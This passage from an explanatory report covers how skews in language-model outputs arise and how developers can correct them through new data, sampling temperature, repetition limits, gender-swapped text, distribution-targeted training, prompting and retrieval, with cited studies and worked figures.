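The same problem affects other audits. Guey and colleagues compared "a Black man" with a man of unstated race, so their result could partly reflect the effect of adding any physical description. Keita and colleagues asked four models which race each résumé was meant to suggest. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for White ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and White résumés was therefore closer to comparing Black résumés with unlabelled ones. Names can suggest race without an explicit label, but they also suggest class, age and nationality.

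Countries aren't interchangeable either. One of Elbouanani and colleagues' templates describes blocked aid deliveries and mass displacement in areas that a given country governs. The text could come from a news report if the country is Syria, but it reads like fiction or a mistake if the country is Sweden, so a model might reasonably be less sure how to classify the Sweden version.

Even a perfect name swap shows only that the name changes the output. Neither a swap nor a forced choice shows that the name's frequency in the corpus is the cause. North Korea gets plenty of coverage in English but still has the lowest score of any country, probably because of how it is covered. The Japanese power company TEPCO also scores badly, presumably because so much writing about it concerns the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

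To find the cause, researchers would have to change the text about a few countries in an open corpus and retrain the model, much as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns. Neither Elbouanani and colleagues nor Kerche and colleagues ran such an experiment.

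## Correcting the skew in the data, the training and the sampling

Developers can address a skew by changing the corpus, the training process, or how the model generates text. Changing the corpus affects everything the model learns from it, but testing the change requires training a new model. Changing a prompt takes almost no effort, but it helps only the people who use that prompt.

### Collecting new text

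Weighting schemes can do little for a language with almost no text. On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to collect more. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), the coalition has 60 partners, including Google, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The partners aim, within five years, to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. They plan to build open datasets and benchmarks, and to turn the data into working tools.

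The coalition is too new to have measurable effects and has not settled its governance. Its goal doesn't define how well a tool must work to count. But the need is clear enough. An Anthropic executive told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

Some of the new data will be speech, which the web mostly lacks. Project Vaani, which Google funds, aims to record more than 150,000 hours of audio across every district in India. At 150 words a minute, that is about 1.35 billion words if all of it is transcribed. This would greatly increase the data for a dialect with no web pages, though it is still far less than the trillions of tokens in an English corpus.

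*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch-first corpus with 36 billion Dutch tokens, 207 billion English tokens, 48 billion German and Danish tokens, and 232 billion tokens of computer code. The team accepted only text whose licence allows commercial use and doesn't require derived works to carry the same licence. This excluded Wikipedia, so they converted facts from the free database Wikidata into Dutch sentences. The rule also excluded most of the web. Seven crawls contained 2.8 billion Dutch tokens on pages with some Creative Commons licence, but only about 40 million remained after the team checked the licences.

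The new corpus has its own skew. About 63% of its Dutch tokens come from councils, parliament, courts and other public bodies. Another 17% are machine translations of English and Spanish YouTube transcripts, which contain little about Dutch people. The team will train its own model on a further 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners to fill some of the gaps. The paper doesn't include tests of a trained model, so the corpus's effect on outputs is unknown.

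The team's language filter scored Dutch dialects lower than standard Dutch. To avoid discarding dialects, they read borderline samples from each collection and adjusted the cut-offs, a precaution that would be useful elsewhere.

### Sampling scarce languages more often

Developers who already have some text in a language can increase its mixing ratio. The usual method applies the temperature formula from text generation to whole languages. If |L| is the amount of text in language L, then its share of training is

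p(L) = |L|^(1/T) / Σ |L′|^(1/T)

where the sum covers all languages. At T = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and higher values make the shares more equal. Take two languages with 99% and 1% of the text, and set T to 2, which raises each share to the power 0.5. The square roots are 0.995 and 0.1, which add up to 1.095. Dividing each by this total gives 91% and 9%. The small language gets nine times its natural share, while the large one loses about a twelfth.

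Settings vary a lot in practice. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), which covers eleven languages used in South-East Asia, sets T at 1.21, which reduces English's share from 94.3% to 89.7%. *mmBERT* (2025) lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 during training and added the smallest of its more than 1,800 languages only at the end, which limited how often the model saw the same scarce text.

Up-sampling small languages can make a model worse at large ones. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raising the sampling temperature T from 1.43 to 3.33 improved perplexity in the low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22 but worsened it in one high-resource language from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they did not up-sample the small ones.

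Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found a cost even when English kept the same share. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and changed only how they divided the rest:

| Languages | English test score, natural shares | English test score, T = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
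| 100 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Adding languages did little harm to performance, but making their shares of the training data more even did hurt it. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get less text at higher sampling temperatures. That can't easily explain the whole gap, because with 25 languages the model predicted English text equally well under both sampling schemes.

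They also found that over-sampling very small languages brings in more badly written or mislabelled text, and they recommend spending money on collecting and cleaning such text rather than on elaborate balancing. In another experiment, they held the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of the total. Performance in the other languages barely fell. Models sometimes learn arbitrary facts only once those facts exceed a critical share of the training mix, but learning a language seems to depend more on the total amount of text in it, perhaps because languages share so much structure.

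### Where repetition stops helping

A higher share for a scarce language means repeating its text. If a run trains on D tokens in total, a source has U unique tokens, and its mixing ratio is h, the number of passes over it is

r = h × D / U

Suppose that in the 99/1 example both the corpus and the training run have a trillion tokens. The small language has 10 billion unique tokens and supplies 91 billion of the training tokens, so the model trains on each unique token about nine times. A language with 0.1% of the corpus would get 3.1% of training, or 31 passes over its data.

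Earlier work found that repetition was useful up to about four passes, but those runs repeated the entire corpus. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed scarce text with plenty of fresh text in more than 2,000 training runs. Their main experiments combined English with between 50 million and 1 billion unique tokens of German. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The fresh English kept the model from memorising the German too quickly.

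They estimate the value of repeated text as

effective tokens = U × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))]

where k controls how quickly repetition loses value. If k were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6 times the unique text, and 20 passes only 9.5 times. The formula levels off, but real training can do worse than that. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that too much repetition makes the prediction error rise again, as Sedova and colleagues also observed.

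By this standard, nine passes are safe and 31 are probably too many. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes one remedy, UniMax, which gives languages equal shares but limits the number of passes over each. Another is to accept slightly worse text. Sedova and colleagues got a lower error from a broader set of good English pages than from repeating the top 1%. Their models had at most 805 million parameters, and larger ones needed fewer passes, so the limit for today's leading models could be lower than 15.

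### Changing the text itself

Developers can create text that treats women and men equally by rewriting the text they have. They can't find it with a language filter, as they can Swahili text. In counterfactual data augmentation, they add a second version of each sentence that mentions gender, swapping words such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt".

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this and other methods on BabyLMs, small models that learn from about 100 million words. Male words were twice as common as female ones in their corpus. Training one of these models took just over 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard language model from 2018. This made it affordable to include control runs:

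| Change to the corpus | Stereotype bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped sentences (corpus grows by 59%) | Clearly lower | Worse at first, then close to normal |
| Control: duplicate as many random sentences | Slightly lower | Same loss |
| Delete toxic or hateful sentences (3.39% of the total) | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Control: delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller reduction | Same loss |
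| Have a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Randomly change gender or race in 84.9% of passages | Lower than with swapped sentences | Slightly better |

The controls make these results much more convincing. Balancing gender reduced bias more than adding text did, and deleting abusive text reduced it more than shrinking the corpus did. The swapping experiment gave similar results across four random seeds.

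It's less clear how well BabyLMs predict the behaviour of larger models. Trhlik and colleagues compared how several debiasing methods affected their BabyLM and BERT, and found a correlation of 0.981. But they used canonical correlation, which chooses the weights that make two sets of results match best, so a high value is easy to get with only a few methods. BERT is also far smaller than current models, and it fills in missing words rather than writing stories. The experiments measured whether models preferred stereotyped sentences to others, so they don't show whether a model would write about more women.

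A more basic limit is that swapping can put a woman in a sentence about plumbers without adding any of the history of women who were plumbers.

### Rewarding a target distribution

Ordinary post-training scores each answer separately, so it can't reward a model for making 21 out of 100 software developers women. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) got around this by making the model choose a group first. The model generates a special token that stands for "male" or "female", then writes an answer to match. One part of the training sets the probabilities of these tokens to the target shares, and another makes the answer agree with the token.

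They tested 39 occupations in the United States and Britain, with targets for gender, race and sentiment. Some of the gender targets came from official statistics and the rest were equal shares. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 26.7 pp |
| State the target shares in the prompt | 31.1 pp |
| Fine-tune on examples in the right proportions | 13.5 pp |
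| Preference training (DPO) | 33.3 pp |
| Choose the group first | 8.5 pp |

The method also worked on occupations not used in training, but it made no difference to gender in longer stories about a day in someone's life. A developer who tested only short answers would therefore think the problem was nearly solved. With equal shares as the target, the error for American occupations in the longer stories was 38 points before and after.

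Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, instead compare several answers to the same prompt. The training program generates 16 answers, sorts them into categories, and calculates each category's share. The simplest version adds this reward to each answer:

reward = target share − observed share

Suppose the target share is 20% for each of five languages, and ten of the 16 answers are in English and one is in Hindi. Subtracting the observed share from the target gives each English answer 0.2 − 0.625 = −0.425 and the Hindi answer 0.2 − 0.0625 = +0.14. Another version divides the target share by the observed share and subtracts 1. It gives the Hindi answer +2.2, so it favours rare categories much more strongly.

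Kulkarni and colleagues used this to control which language a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used to solve mathematics problems, and which programming language it used to write code. When the target was an equal share for each language, the model matched it closely, but its accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than when it was trained only for correct answers. Part of that loss may come from using languages in which the model is weaker.

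The method can't bring back a category that has disappeared. If all 16 answers are in English, they all get the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. This would be a serious problem for very small groups, because a group with a target share of 1% would be missing from 16 answers 85% of the time, even if the model matched the target perfectly. Kulkarni and colleagues also haven't tested the method on demographic groups.

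### Asking for several answers

Users who can't retrain a model can ask it for several answers with their probabilities, a method Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. Ordinary software then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities, because post-trained models are bad at making random choices themselves.

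Asking a model to write out the distribution of answers directly works well on some tasks. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. When it played individual respondents, the distance between its answers and the real ones averaged 0.46. When it wrote out the percentages directly, the distance fell to 0.22. For cases that need separate respondents, they found that varying the wording of the question and the order of the options reduced the error by 21% at no extra cost.

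Other tests are less encouraging. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking for every answer the model can think of. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for every answer and 87.2% when asked for probabilities. Small models may not be able to produce the required format at all. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters often gave every answer a probability of zero, and the method reduced its error by at most 12%.

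Stating the desired shares in the prompt is more direct, but it usually fails when each request is separate. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2, could produce random numbers from 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, ten models failed every test. Six models also systematically missed the requested demographic shares when they wrote descriptions of people for an image generator. General requests for variety are unreliable too, as the uneven results for caste in Indian stories showed.

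A better way to get exact shares is to make the random choice outside the model. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system for image generators that looks up population figures and turns "a doctor" into separate requests for doctors of different races, in proportion to those figures. It supplies no figures when there is no obvious population, as for "a happy person". This method almost guarantees the intended shares, but someone has to choose the categories, and the model may still portray each group stereotypically.

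### Retrieving documents

If a model knows too little about a subject, software can search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that this retrieval made a model's accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents its training corpus contained. Retrieval also suits the approach of van Oort and colleagues, who want their model to explain information from external databases rather than store it all.

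Retrieval helps only if a relevant document exists and the search finds it. A search engine that favours well-linked pages can reproduce the crawler's skew, and the model must still be able to process the document's language well enough to use it. Longer prompts also take more compute to process.

Retrieval does less to increase how often a model mentions underrepresented groups that the user hasn't named. A question about the Muscogee Nation gives the software something to search for, but a request for a story about an American family doesn't lead it to retrieve anything about a Muscogee one.

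### Can better data be enough?

One reason to correct the corpus is that base models can reproduce its skew. GPT-NeoX named countries at almost the same rates as its corpus, and OLMo 7B's gender associations for occupations followed the gender balance in its corpus, Dolma. Retraining experiments, including those of Trhlik and colleagues, also show that changing the text can change the bias.

Kerche and colleagues consider bias an intrinsic feature of generative AI, rooted in uneven historical data and design choices, and not an error that developers can correct. They are right that no corpus is neutral, but that doesn't make any particular skew permanent. The retraining experiments are good evidence that at least some skews can be corrected.

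A stronger objection is that much of the skew in assistants arises after pretraining. Jang and colleagues tested this by changing only the model's parameters. They took the difference between OLMo 2's parameters before and after training on example answers, then added different amounts of it to the base model. When they asked for answers in set proportions, the average distance from those proportions was 0.236 with 0% of the difference added, 0.317 with 100%, and 0.410 with 125%. The pretraining corpus was the same in every case, so a better one might not have prevented the increase.

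Post-training also uses data, so part of this disagreement is about which data to improve. When a model can't write Tigrinya or a fact is missing from its training data, the natural remedy is to add new text, though retrieval can also supply facts. When a model can describe a group but rarely mentions it, changing the post-training data or the sampling is probably faster and cheaper. It makes sense to change the corpus to address hostile associations, though post-training may limit how often they appear.

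The missing experiment is to train two large models on corpora that differ only in balance, then give both the same post-training. If the resulting assistants' outputs were nearly identical, rebalancing the corpus would do little to correct their skew. Experiments with BabyLMs can't settle this because those models don't go through that kind of post-training.

### Over-correction

A fix can replace one skew with another. When Jiang and colleagues used DPO to try to get equal numbers of men and women, all four models made each occupation entirely male or entirely female in short answers, an error of exactly 50 points.

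Banning the most common answer doesn't restore balance either. GPT-4o most often chose 42 when asked for a random number, and when Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. A model told to avoid the kind of Hindu wedding it usually produces might just default to another kind.

The choice of target can cause over-correction even when the method works perfectly. The random changes in Trhlik and colleagues' last experiment used three gender categories in roughly equal numbers, so about 35% of the gender changes made someone non-binary, far above any plausible population share. That might be acceptable for breaking stereotypes, but not in a model that should reflect a real population.

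Some fixes can worsen the skew, such as giving a model demographic profiles so that it represents minorities better. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open models the demographic profile of the person whose judgement they were supposed to predict. The profiles moved the models' judgements closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly on what counts as offensive.

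To catch such failures, a developer can choose a set of measures and acceptable limits before making the change, then test the old and new versions on the same prompts. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Before | After | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among engineers | 3% | 15% | 12–18% |
| Women among nurses | 88% | 97% | 84–90% |
| Black people among engineers | 5% | 1% | 4–8% |
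| Men among soldiers in a First World War trench | 100% | 85% | At least 99% |
| Correct answers to general questions | 80.0% | 79.5% | At least 78% |

The fix achieves its aim for engineers but fails the next three checks. It has added women in every occupation instead of correcting each one, and most of the new engineers are evidently not Black. An average across occupations could hide these problems, so the developer should look at each occupation and at combinations of groups. The developer can then swap names in prompts to test whether the model has started to treat anyone worse, and use prompts with new wording to test whether the fix works beyond its training examples.

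A developer needs about 4,900 independent questions per version to show, with 80% power, that accuracy has not dropped by 2 points from 80%. Fewer are enough if both versions answer the same questions. After Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score fell from 67.6% to 65.2%. They call the overall effect on general ability negligible, but the instruction-following test has only about 500 prompts, so the true loss could be zero or several points.

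Developers also need to repeat the checks after any later training. Kulkarni and colleagues started with models that used five languages almost equally, then trained them further, rewarding only correct answers. This training made one model answer school mathematics problems mostly in Chinese and another answer competition problems mostly in Spanish.
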